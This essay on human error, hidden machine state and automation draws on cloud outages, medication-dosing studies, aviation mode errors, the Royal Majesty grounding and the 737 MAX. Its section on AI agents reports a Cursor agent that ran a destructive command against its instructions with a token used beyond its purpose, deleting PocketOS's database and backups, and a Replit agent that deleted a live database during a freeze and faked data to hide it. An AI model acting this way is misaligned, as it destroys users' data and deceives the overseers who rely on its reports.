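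The S3 team was trying to find out why the billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, an authorised team member following an established procedure ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used. They entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended.

The extra servers supported two other subsystems. One, the index, holds the location of every stored object in the region, and S3 needs it for every request to read, list, store or delete. The other assigns space to new objects. Both lost so much capacity that the team had to restart them completely, and S3 could not serve requests in the meantime. Other AWS services that relied on S3 failed too.

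By 12:26 the index could handle some requests again, and by 1:18 it had fully recovered. The second subsystem needed a working index before it could recover, so S3 did not return to normal until 1:54, four hours and 17 minutes after the command. AWS had designed S3 to keep working when it lost servers, but had not completely restarted these subsystems in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously since then, and the restart took longer than the team expected. For the first two hours AWS could not update the individual entries on its public status page, because the program for editing them depended on S3.

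The plan was sound, and the error was an ordinary slip. With the right input, the same command would have been routine maintenance. Reason argues that circumstances largely determine how much harm an error does, and that managers, journalists and lawyers are wrong to assume that a disaster must have come from a huge blunder.

A similar incident happened on 6 February 2025 at Cloudflare, which provides network and storage services for websites. While handling a routine complaint about one phishing site, staff mistakenly disabled the gateway to the company's whole R2 storage service for 59 minutes. Cloudflare blamed human error and a lack of safeguards to validate the action.

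### Moving a check into the tool

After the outage, AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity.

The second change moves part of the task's complexity from the user to the tool. Before the outage, the operator had to make sure that a removal was safe. Now the tool stores a minimum capacity for each subsystem and checks each removal against it. The operator still chooses which servers to remove, so the tool still extends the user in that step, but AWS has automated the check that enough capacity will remain.

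Engineers also have to set each minimum and revise it as the service grows. If they set one too high, the tool will block a removal that somebody needs, and if they set it too low, the tool will allow a harmful one, perhaps by an operator who has stopped checking because the tool usually refuses bad requests. The speed limit doesn't depend on these minimums. It gives people time to notice a problem and stop, but it also slows every correct removal.

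Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms and flight decks, recommends checking the effects of actions rather than their order, except where the order matters. A check on effects applies however the operator reaches a result. The AWS minimum checks effects, so it can stop mistakes as well as slips. It would block both an operator who mistyped a number and one who typed the intended number but had misjudged how many servers the index needed. An "Are you sure?" message would probably stop neither, since both believe they entered the right command.

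### How often people get doses wrong

Outages show the effects an error can have, but not how often people make errors. *Systematic evaluation of errors occurring during the preparation of intravenous medication* (Parshuram, To and colleagues, 2008) measured the error rate for a common hospital task. The researchers asked 118 nurses, anaesthesia staff and pharmacy staff to do ten dose calculations each, along with rounding and measuring exercises, and then to prepare four morphine infusions. A laboratory measured the strength of the finished infusions. The researchers counted a result as wrong if it was off by at least 10%, or at least 5% for measured volumes.

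| Task | Number checked | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating the volume of drug | 1,180 | 4.9% |
| Rounding to a mark on the syringe | 1,180 | 2.5% |
| Measuring a volume | 1,767 | 1.6% |
| Mixing | 451 | 1.6% |
| Finished infusion | 464 | 34.7% |

Fourteen of the calculations (1.2%) were wrong by a factor of ten, as happens when someone misplaces a decimal point.

The participants used calculators for most of the calculations and got 3.8% of those wrong, compared with 10.1% of the ones they did without. For errors of a factor of two or more, the rates were 3.1% and 5.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. That means about 30 of the 37 errors made with a calculator were this large, compared with about 11 of the 21 made without one. The numbers are small, and the participants chose for themselves when to use a calculator. Still, this pattern is what one would expect from an extending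 tool, because a calculator prevents arithmetic errors, but if the user puts the decimal point one place off, the answer will still be wrong by a factor of ten.

The morphine infusions also roughly test the arithmetic at the start of this section, because everyone prepared the same 0.6-milligram infusion from both stocks. Participants got 60% of the infusions wrong with the stronger stock, compared with 31% with the weaker one. The share that were off by a factor of two or more fell from 27% to 3%. Participants always used the weaker stock last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Misreading the syringe cannot explain all of the errors, since errors in small volumes were only 1–2% in the separate measuring exercise.

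These error rates are for one person working without a colleague to check the result. The participants were in a quiet room and knew they were being tested. Earlier studies that observed staff covertly found errors in up to 65% of infusions.

### Skill, seniority and recent practice

When a tool extends the user, the results vary with the user's skill. Bainbridge describes process operators changing a plant's output by hand from one steady level to another. An experienced operator makes very few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and overcorrects, so the output swings around the target.

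The same seems to hold when an AI system supplies information and the person decides how to use it. The chatbot in the web game experiment by Balepur and colleagues worked this way, and stronger programmers built more accurate games. A snippet of code is less useful to someone who can't tell where it belongs or whether it fits. Only about 27 students used the chatbot, so the study is better evidence that expertise matters than of how much it matters.

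Seniority is a poor guide to this kind of skill. In the study by Parshuram and colleagues, people with more years of professional experience were more likely to prepare an infusion wrongly, while those who had prepared more infusions in the previous week were less likely to. Of the participants who had prepared none that week, 96% got at least one of their four infusions wrong, compared with 67% of those who had prepared more than ten. Seniority, recent practice and profession together explained only 14% of the variation in how many errors people made, so a supervisor could not use them to identify who will make errors.

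The number of errors a participant made in calculating had almost no relation to the number they made in measuring or mixing. An employer who wants to know whether someone can prepare an infusion should therefore test the whole job. Employers can't rely on people's own estimates, because participants put their error rate at 9% on average, when more than a third of the infusions were wrong.

### Fatigue, interruptions and time pressure

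In the same study, the less people had slept in the previous 24 hours, the further their infusions were from the right strength.

Conditions on a working ward also have large effects. *Prevalence and determinants of intravenous admixture preparation errors* reports a study in which researchers secretly observed nursing staff at a Dutch university hospital. They found at least one error in 367 of 614 drug mixtures and judged 11% of the errors potentially harmful. The odds of an error were 2.3 times as high when preparation was interrupted, 3.4 times as high between 2 and 6 in the afternoon as between 7 and 10 in the morning, and four times as high for preparations with several steps as for those with one. Because odds differ from probabilities, if half of all uninterrupted mixtures contained an error, multiplying the odds by 2.3 would raise the share to about 70%.

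Reason explains that interruptions do so much damage because people returning to a task may overestimate how much they had done and skip a step, or underestimate it and repeat one. A syringe doesn't record which steps its user has completed, so a repeated step can lead to a double dose.

In the Dutch hospital, the odds of an error in a mixture were only about a seventh as high on children's wards as on adult wards. This is surprising because *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* cites reports that children are up to three times as likely as adults to experience medication errors, and lists complex dose calculations among the possible reasons. Perhaps staff on the children's wards had better procedures or more practice with difficult preparations. If so, good procedures or practice can keep a difficult task from producing more errors.

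People have less time to be careful in an emergency. In a simulated resuscitation of a child, *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery* compared the usual way of preparing drugs with an app that helped nurses prepare them. With the usual method, 14 of 20 doses were wrong, and the worst was more than 50 times the prescribed amount. With the app, none of 20 was wrong. Two doses that nurses had miscalculated came out right by luck, so checking only the final dose would have missed those errors. The trial was small, but the difference is too large to be chance. Because the app takes over part of the task, whether it lowers the total number of errors also depends on what happens when the app is wrong.

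### Reach that exceeds knowledge

A powerful tool lets people act on things they do not fully understand. *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), from the software hosting company GitLab, gives an example. GitLab kept its database on a main server and a copy on a standby server. One evening the copy fell too far behind. To rebuild it, the engineers had to empty the standby's data directory and run a program to copy everything across.

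The copying program appeared to hang, but it was behaving normally. It waits silently until the main server starts to send data, which neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's official documentation made clear. An engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left files in the way and decided to empty the directory again. This was a mistake, because the plan rested on a wrong idea of what the program was doing. The engineer then made a slip by running the deletion on the main server instead of the standby.

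One short command deletes a directory, whether the person typing it understands the database or is guessing. According to the engineers' log quoted by InfoQ (2017), the engineer noticed the mistake after a second or two, and 4.5 of about 300 gigabytes were left.

Tools can also help with the wrong part of a job. *Medication knowledge, certainty, and risk of errors in health care* tested health workers with 42 questions. They got 80% of the dose calculations right, and only 7% of their answers on that topic were rated as having a high risk of error. On drug management, which covers regulations, storage, dispensing and giving the drug, they got 53% right, and 26% of their answers had a high risk. A calculator would have helped these workers most with dose calculations, which they already knew best, and would not have helped anyone who did not know how to store or give the drug.

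### Why operators catch many of these errors early

The GitLab engineer noticed the slip almost at once, which would have been soon enough in most work. Bainbridge reports that people who control a process by hand often see the results of their actions within a few seconds and correct their own errors. They have just acted, so they know what they meant to do and what should happen next, and they are looking at the place where it should happen. In one incident that Norman collected, someone about to pour tea noticed that the spout was over an open tomato can next to the cup. People lose this advantage when an AI agent works unattended, because nobody is watching when the wrong action occurs.

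*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) defines the recovery interval as the time in which a person can still correct an error. Whether people correct it in that time depends on whether they can see its effect and reverse it. The book also points out that incident reports include only the errors that nobody corrected in time, so they make slips look more dangerous than they usually are. Nobody knows how many slips people catch. Norman refused to give percentages from his own collection of slips because observers are selective about what they write down.

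Quick feedback helps less with mistakes, because an operator who misunderstands the situation may see every effect of an action and still think all is well. Woods and colleagues reviewed studies of real and simulated emergencies at nuclear power plants and found that wrong assessments were mostly corrected by other crew members who came to the problem with a fresh view. A second person is therefore most useful before hearing the first person's conclusion.

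### When the effect is delayed or permanent

Operators don't get quick feedback when an action takes effect long after they have moved on. Jones describes such a case in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*. Engineers were replacing the credentials, a kind of password, that the R2 gateway uses to reach stored data. At 20:19 they entered two commands but left out the option that specifies the live system, so the commands applied to a different copy of the gateway and the live one kept the old credentials. At 20:37 the engineers deleted the old credentials because they believed the change had worked.

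The deletion took time to spread through the storage system, so the first signs of trouble didn't appear until 21:38, 79 minutes after the slip. During the outage every attempt to store data failed, as did about 35% of attempts to read it. The engineers suspected a problem with how the new credentials were spreading, and at 22:30 they tried installing another set. They left out the same option again, so this changed nothing on the live system. At 22:36 they looked at the live system's release history and found the cause, and nine minutes later the service was working.

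By then the slip had become a mistake, because the engineers believed that the live system had the new credentials and chose their next steps on that basis. Cloudflare has since required staff to make this change through a release tool that enforces the choice of system, another check moved into the machine. It also made the gateway's logs show which credentials are in use, and staff must confirm that these are the new ones before deleting the old, so they get this feedback while they can still act on it.

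Seeing an error's effect at once helps little if nobody can reverse it. GitLab's engineer stopped the deletion within seconds, but the company found that its regular database backups had been failing. The backup program was the wrong version for the database, and the receiving mail server had rejected the emails that should have warned staff. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had made about six hours earlier for another purpose. Copying it back took around 18 hours, and the company lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

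GitLab responded to its outage differently from AWS. It decided to make it more obvious which server an engineer is using and to improve its backups, but not to stop engineers from running dangerous commands. It argued that a safer delete command would protect against one error but not against a corrupted disk or the many other ways to lose data. This is a good argument where recovery is possible and people regularly test it. A nurse who injects ten times the intended dose cannot take it back, so the protection has to come before the injection, from a weaker stock solution or from a colleague who calculates the dose separately.

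## Errors to expect when the machine's state is hidden

The GitLab engineer noticed the wrong deletion within a second or two. When automation hides complexity, an operator may see no sign of an error, because they did what they meant to do and it would have been right if the machine had been in the state they believed it was in.

### How the operator's picture and the machine come apart

A *mode* is a state of a machine that determines what its controls do and what its displays mean. Someone who leaves caps lock on by mistake makes a simple *mode error* when they type a sentence, because they press the right keys but get the wrong letters. The error does little harm because only the user changes the keyboard's mode and the capitals appear at once.

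In the early 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied what happens when neither of those things is true. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, cite their work on mode errors as a classic example of how automation has introduced new types of error rather than reducing errors. On an airliner the operator's picture typically goes wrong in four steps:

1. The pilot selects a mode and a target, such as an altitude, and from then on expects a certain behaviour.
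2. The autopilot changes mode. It may have reached the target, it may be keeping the aircraft within safe limits, or the pilot may have made an input that has a second effect under the present conditions.
3. A few letters change on a display, often while the pilot is busy with something else.
4. The pilot acts as the old mode would require, or does nothing because the old mode would require nothing.

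An Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in February 1990 after the crew missed a change in the autopilot's mode. In Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude already set. Because the aircraft was so close to the old target, the selection also switched the autopilot to "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. The pilot probably did not expect a mode change and so had no reason to look for one. The crew discovered it ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to build up enough thrust to prevent the crash.

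Displays can have modes too. In one airliner of that period, pilots entered either a vertical speed or a descent angle in the same window, where 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, an aircraft on a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who misread the mode could descend four times as fast as intended.

With older devices, losing track of the mode usually did not matter until the operator did something. An autopilot that can fly most of a route by itself will keep flying in the wrong mode without any input, so the operator's error can be failing to step in.

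Researchers use the term *automation surprise* for when a machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Operators and developers describe these events differently. *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (Woods, 2015) lists typical questions from operators, such as "How did we get into this mode?", beside typical replies from developers, such as "System performed as designed." Both the question and the reply can be fair. At Bangalore, for example, the autopilot seems to have changed mode as its designers intended.

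### What 20 pilots knew about their autopilot

Sarter and Woods also tested whether pilots could keep track of modes. Twenty airline pilots each flew a Boeing 737-300 simulator for one hour. Fourteen had considerable experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training on it.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each of the 20 pilots how they would abort at 40 knots. At that speed, pilots must disconnect the automatic throttle as well as pull back the thrust levers. Sixteen described a procedure that left the automatic throttle connected, and only three of them corrected themselves when the researchers asked about it directly. Of the four who remembered to disconnect it, one thought this was standard procedure and did not know the reason. Only five pilots could name both main mode indications that should appear during the takeoff run.

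Later the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The signal's symbols disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, so a disappearing symbol is evidently a weak warning.

Experience helped prevent some errors. On 11 occasions, a pilot entered a new target but did not engage a mode that would act on it, so the aircraft did not follow the target. The six trainees made nine of these errors and the 14 experienced pilots made two. The groups did not differ much on the takeoff question, though. Pilots get plenty of practice engaging modes on regular airline flights, but almost none abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots.

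The pilots described the abandoned takeoff rather than performing it. Two said they would hold the levers back by hand to be safe, which might have worked. The study is also small, old and limited to one type of aircraft. It is better evidence that experienced operators can have gaps in their knowledge than of how often those gaps cause trouble. Some pilots said afterwards that they had never realised they had this gap, so asking operators whether they understand a machine is unlikely to reveal such gaps.

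### How compensation hides a fault

A machine that compensates for a fault can produce a *masked failure* even if its display is perfectly accurate.

Suppose a fault pushes an aircraft off its heading with a slowly growing force *f*, and the autopilot pushes back with a force *u*. A good autopilot keeps *u* equal to *f*, so the two cancel and the heading stays steady. The fault then shows only in *u*, and a pilot watching the heading sees no sign of it. If *f* grows by one unit a minute and the autopilot can supply at most 30, the heading looks normal for half an hour and then begins to slip. If the pilot disconnects the autopilot at that point, nothing counters the 30 units of force that it had been holding back. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the push within the first few minutes.

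*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. This would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled over, fell 31,500 feet before they regained control, and was badly damaged.

A machine's effort to compensate for a problem is sometimes visible, but operators can still miss it. In a fuel leak that a crew reported to NASA in 1987, probably the one described earlier, the autopilot was turning the control wheel in front of the pilots to keep the aircraft level. The captain noticed the wheel's angle only after the second officer remarked on an odd fuel reading. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. It was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. Norman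 later took part in an informal replay in a NASA simulator, where the person acting as second officer missed the wheel's position despite having read the incident report.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, described earlier, lost its satellite signal while its screen continued to look normal. On 10 June 1995, it ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) lets readers compare what the officers believed with the ship's real state as events unfolded.

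The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston. Its GPS receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite signals and sent it to an autopilot, which steered along a programmed track and showed the ship on a radar map. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates the position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. Dead reckoning does not account for wind and current pushing a ship sideways.

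| Time | What the officers saw or did | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, about 12:30 | The navigator compares the GPS with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, and they agree to within about a mile | Both systems are working |
| 12:52 | The receiver, in the chart room behind the main console, chirps for one second and shows the letters SOL and DR | The antenna cable has come loose and the receiver has switched to dead reckoning |
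| 13:11 | The map shows the ship on its track | After a brief recovery, the satellite signal is gone for the rest of the voyage |
| 10 June, 18:45 | A radar target appears where the chief officer expects the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | It is probably another buoy, which marks a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights, but the map still shows the ship on its track | The red lights are on Nantucket, too far from the lanes for ships there to see them normally |
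| About 22:00 | The second officer tells the captain that they have seen the next buoy, which is untrue | The ship is in the shoals east of Nantucket |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The water is shallow |
| 22:25 | The ship has swerved, and it grounds as the captain orders a turn | It is about 17 miles west of its track |

The navigator's comparison with Loran-C was a proper check, but it came 22 minutes too early.

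The ship grounded about 33½ hours after the first loss of signal. (The NTSB's figure of "more than 34 hours" fits the time since departure.) The ship drifted 17 miles in that time, an average of half a knot. Its own speed averaged nearly 19 knots, so it slid sideways about one mile for every 37 it moved forward, too little for anyone on the bridge to feel.

The autopilot's alarm for bad position data did not sound. It was designed to sound when the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had switched modes, both positions came from dead reckoning, using the same compass and speed sensor. They therefore had the same error, and the difference between them stayed practically zero however large that error became. At the average rate of drift, the position on the map would have been more than 200 metres from the ship's true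 position after about 13 minutes. Loran-C could have revealed the error only after about two hours, because near Bermuda it agreed with a working GPS only to within half a mile to a mile.

The autopilot also did not detect the mode change, although it and the GPS receiver both worked as their makers intended. Raytheon's receiver kept labelling its positions as GPS data and marked them invalid in a separate code. STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to read that code because it expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks or stop sending. STN Atlas said it learned during the ship's construction that Loran-C would be the backup, but that nobody told it about the dead-reckoning mode. The NTSB still held that STN Atlas should have made the autopilot read the code, since the company claimed compatibility with the standard that contained the code.

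### The checks that could have caught the drift

The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a paper chart, as the captain required, but they copied the position from the GPS receiver. The chart agreed with the map because both used the receiver's position. The officers read the coordinates from the receiver's screen, which was about three inches high and also displayed SOL, meaning that the receiver had no valid satellite position, and DR, for dead reckoning. All the officers knew what these letters meant, but none recalled seeing them before the grounding.

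Loran-C was working throughout and showed the right position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified to comparing it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and finding a difference of about a mile. At the average rate of drift, the real difference by then was about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

The ship also had a depth alarm, which the officers normally set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. On this voyage it was still set to zero, the setting for harbours. At three metres, it would have sounded several times before the grounding, perhaps as much as 40 minutes before. The one radar in use was set to a range of six miles, but a range of 12 miles would have shown Nantucket.

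The officers had reason to expect a louder warning, because earlier GPS faults on the ship, which they called "chopping", had made the radar map jump about and had usually set off the autopilot's alarm. They came to rely on that alarm, which was meant as a backup, instead of the letters on the receiver. The loose cable caused no jumping and no alarm. A few months before, the company had reduced the chopping by moving the antenna, so the officers had even less reason to doubt the GPS.

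The hidden mode explains the first 31 hours or so better than the last two. With nothing to see on the open ocean, only the receiver's small screen and Loran-C could have revealed the drift. From about 20:30, the lookouts could see evidence of it and were reporting it aloud. The NTSB's statement of probable cause covers both periods, citing the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's poor training, the deficient design and the second officer's failure to act on several cues.

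### A function missing from the pilots' manual

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have recognised the mode by reading the letters that indicated it. Boeing had left the function out of the manual for the pilots of the first 737 MAX to crash, so they had no way to recognise it.

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It worked only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. If the pilots pressed a switch to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped, then started again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high.

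On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS, an automated flight-control function, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The wheels beside the pilots' knees turned as the tail moved, but another, harmless system also turns them in normal flight, so the pilots had no way of knowing what was causing the movement. Indonesian investigators listed the lack of a description of MCAS in the flight manuals among the contributing factors.

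A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They cut the electrical power to the tail's motor and landed safely, so a pilot could find the right action without having heard of MCAS, but several other warnings set off by the same bad sensor made it much harder.

After the accident, Boeing and the US aviation authority told airlines how to respond. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had the same kind of sensor fault, and its crew did cut the power. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

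### An AI agent that deleted a company's data

PocketOS makes software for rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted PocketOS's live customer database and the backups with one command to Railway, the company that hosted them. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

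According to Techzine's summary of an account by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it on its own, using an access token it had not been given for that purpose. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, adds that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them.

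| What the company had reason to believe | What was true |
|---|---|
| The agent was working in the staging copy | Its command reached the live system |
| The token was for a limited function | The token gave broad powers at the hosting company |
| The agent's instructions ruled out destructive commands | The instructions did not stop the command |
| If the database was lost, there were backups | The same command deleted the backups |

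A programmer watching the screen could have read the task and the instructions but had few ways of seeing what the agent's token allowed, because a token looks the same whatever permissions it carries. Leaving an agent to work by itself is sensible in a staging copy but dangerous where it can reach live data. This was therefore a mode error by the operator as well as a wrong action by the agent, even though no person typed the command.

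The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents with an AI-written summary. Most public information about the incident comes from Crane. The agent afterwards produced the "confession" that Live Science used for its headline, but a language model's description of its own behaviour is weak evidence of its cause. The mismatch between the token's purpose and its powers explains the deletion better than the confession does.

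The loss at PocketOS was obvious, but an earlier one, in July 2025, was partly masked. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also made up data that concealed the error, according to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). Plausible records are harder to recognize as a problem than an empty database, because the operator has to compare them with another source.

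### Is poor feedback to blame?

Norman argued in a 1990 Royal Society paper that poor feedback causes the accidents that people blame on too much automation. Automation works well under normal conditions, but when it fails or reaches its limits, people have to take over, and they can only do so if they know what has been going on. Designers tend to leave that information out because the machine doesn't need it. For example, a device that holds an aircraft level does what its designer was asked for, even if it doesn't show the crew what it is doing.

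Norman supports this with a thought experiment. A captain hands the controls to the autopilot on one flight and to the first officer on another. From the captain's point of view, both flights are automated. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot compensates silently, whereas the first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more. On this view, the captain loses track of the plane's condition because nobody comments on the work, whether a machine or a person is doing it.

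Norman also describes a commuter flight that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after the captain became incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack. The first officer called out that the approach was too low and got no answer, which was usual for this captain. The case shows that a crew can fail to notice that something is wrong even when no automation is involved. It also weakens the thought experiment, which assumes that human colleagues speak up. When United Airlines had captains feign incapacitation during simulated approaches, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem.

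Norman concedes another difficulty with the argument. In all three of the paper's cases, the information was available but the crew did not attend to it. "Poor feedback" therefore has to include feedback that is present but does not attract attention, and then almost any missed cue can count as evidence for the theory. A fairer test is whether a clearer signal, given as soon as the machine's state changed, would have prevented the accident.

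Better feedback would very probably have helped the officers of the *Royal Majesty*. The installer had not used the receiver's connection for a loud external alarm, and the NTSB concluded that such an alarm would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda. Lee and Seppelt also point out that the map combined data from several instruments without showing how good the data were. However, in the last two hours the second officer did not act on colleagues' spoken reports of something odd, which are just the kind of feedback that Norman recommends.

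Hidden machine state only partly explains the 737 MAX crashes. Better feedback, such as a message naming MCAS, might have saved the Lion Air flight. But the Ethiopian Airlines crew knew enough to cut power to the stabilizer trim motor and still lost the aircraft. Boeing had given MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, enough authority to overpower the pilots, and a better display would not have changed that.

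At PocketOS, the deletion took one command and nine seconds, which is too little time for a person to notice a command, understand it and stop it. Feedback could have helped only if it came before the command ran, as a preview or a request for approval. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even if no one was watching.

Norman's argument therefore holds best for slow failures in which the operator can still act, such as the China Airlines engine and the ship's drift. For fast or overpowering failures, what the machine can do matters more.

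Young and Stanton start from the same paper and reach a stronger conclusion. Norman had written that the automation of the time was at an awkward intermediate level, able to take over the work but not to handle everything that could go wrong, and that designers should make it either more intelligent or less. Young and Stanton would keep a person in active control until a machine can do the whole task with perfect reliability, and until then use its sensors to inform the person. They call this the "cliff-edge" principle, because human involvement stays high and then drops all at once. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman moves closer to this view, recalling the 1990 paper as an argument that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", since supervisors learn to expect it to do its job. This explanation differs from poor feedback, because a supervisor who has stopped looking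 will miss even a good display.

The officers' behaviour late on 10 June supports the later explanation, but these cases are not enough to establish the cliff-edge principle. They are all failures, so they cannot show how many accidents partial automation prevented, and Norman notes that airline accident rates fell as cockpit automation spread. Young and Stanton themselves accept automation of limited sub-tasks, such as stability control in cars. Applying the principle also requires knowing when a machine has become reliable enough, which is hard to judge when its failures are masked.

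Norman doubted that anyone yet knew how to build the talkative autopilot of the thought experiment. A programmer could easily add a warning for excessive rudder or a leaking tank, but the next fault would be a different one, and a separate alarm for every instrument irritates crews more than it informs them. Today's AI agents can at least comment on their work in ordinary language, but the agent at PocketOS described the rules it had broken only after the data was gone.

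## Why people accept a machine's wrong answers

The hidden mode explains why the map on the *Royal Majesty* looked right, but not why nobody checked it against the second receiver, which was working. People also accept wrong answers when they can see the whole answer and only have to decide whether it is right, as when a doctor reads a computer's diagnosis or a programmer reads a command proposed by an AI agent.

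### The user as a filter

Woods described this job in 1985, when developers were building programs to give expert advice in medicine and other fields. In a typical session, the computer asked the user for data and produced a solution, sometimes with a justification. The user accepted the solution or overrode it. Developers judged these programs by whether their solutions were usually correct, and left the user to fetch the data and filter out the bad solutions.

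The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to reject the machine's solution. But the user had no part in working it out, and in practice can only accept or reject it. Woods calls this a responsibility/authority double-bind and sees two ways people escape it. Some always reject the machine's solutions, if necessary by finding or creating reasons to call it unreliable. Others stop deciding and follow the machine whatever the circumstances, because the consequences of wrongly overriding it would be too serious for them. A junior doctor who overrules a correct program has to defend that choice alone, but one who follows a wrong program can cite its output in their defence. The bind doesn't normally arise when a doctor refers a patient to a human specialist, because the specialist takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it.

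Rejecting a solution can also mean redoing the work. Woods quotes an account of a program that lays out an electronic circuit but leaves five wires undone. The engineer finishing the job doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, so they must think through the whole problem from the beginning. A careful user could solve every problem independently and then compare answers, but that saves no time and takes a skill that people may lose if they only accept or reject the machine's answers.

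Researchers then knew very little about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. Woods suggested measuring this ability with signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no judgements based on uncertain evidence.

### What a rejection is worth

The theory separates two properties of a reviewer. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The *response criterion* is how much evidence the reviewer needs before rejecting an output, given how good or bad the possible outcomes are. A suspicious reviewer and a trusting one may have the same sensitivity, but the suspicious one rejects more outputs, both right and wrong.

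Suppose a machine produces 1,000 outputs and 2% of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones and also rejects 5% of the right ones. The reviewer correctly rejects 14 outputs, needlessly rejects 49, and passes 6 errors. The table compares this with a machine that makes a tenth as many errors. The middle column keeps the same reviewer. In the last column, the reviewer has the same sensitivity but needs more evidence to reject an output, and so rejects only 0.5% of the right ones.

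| Per 1,000 outputs | 2% wrong | 0.2% wrong, same reviewer | 0.2% wrong, reviewer needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct rejections | 14 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Needless rejections | 49 | 50 | 5 |
| Errors passed | 6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 22% | 2.7% | 12% |

(The last column uses the standard assumption that the evidence for right and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width.)

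With the more reliable machine, a reviewer who keeps the same habits makes about 36 needless rejections for every error caught. Each one takes time and perhaps leads to an argument with a colleague, and the reviewer learns that suspicions are nearly always mistaken. Reviewers of reliable machines therefore tend to reject less often. In this example, that change cuts the chance of catching any given error from 70% to 34%.

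This may still be sensible. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, given everything the reviewer can see. Let *M* be the harm from passing a wrong output and *N* the harm from a needless rejection. Rejecting is worthwhile when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *N*. If passing an error does 100 times as much harm as a needless rejection, the reviewer should reject whenever *p* is above about 1%. When 2% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer should therefore reject every output unless something about it makes an error less than about half as likely as usual. When 0.2% are wrong, the reviewer should accept every output unless something about it makes an error more than about five times as likely as usual. Even the less vigilant reviewer in the last column passes fewer errors than the original reviewer did with the worse machine.

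The calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful, but one of the rare ones may delete a database. It also assumes that the reviewer still looks as carefully as before. A reviewer who has stopped looking has lost sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is worse than needing more evidence to reject an answer. Both changes make rejections rarer, so an employer can't tell them apart by counting rejections.

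Something similar happens when people search images for disease. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies how people search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that missed cases become more common as the disease becomes rarer. He put the prevalence of disease among people screened in North America at about 0.4%, close to the error rate in the example.

### Missed problems and wrong advice followed

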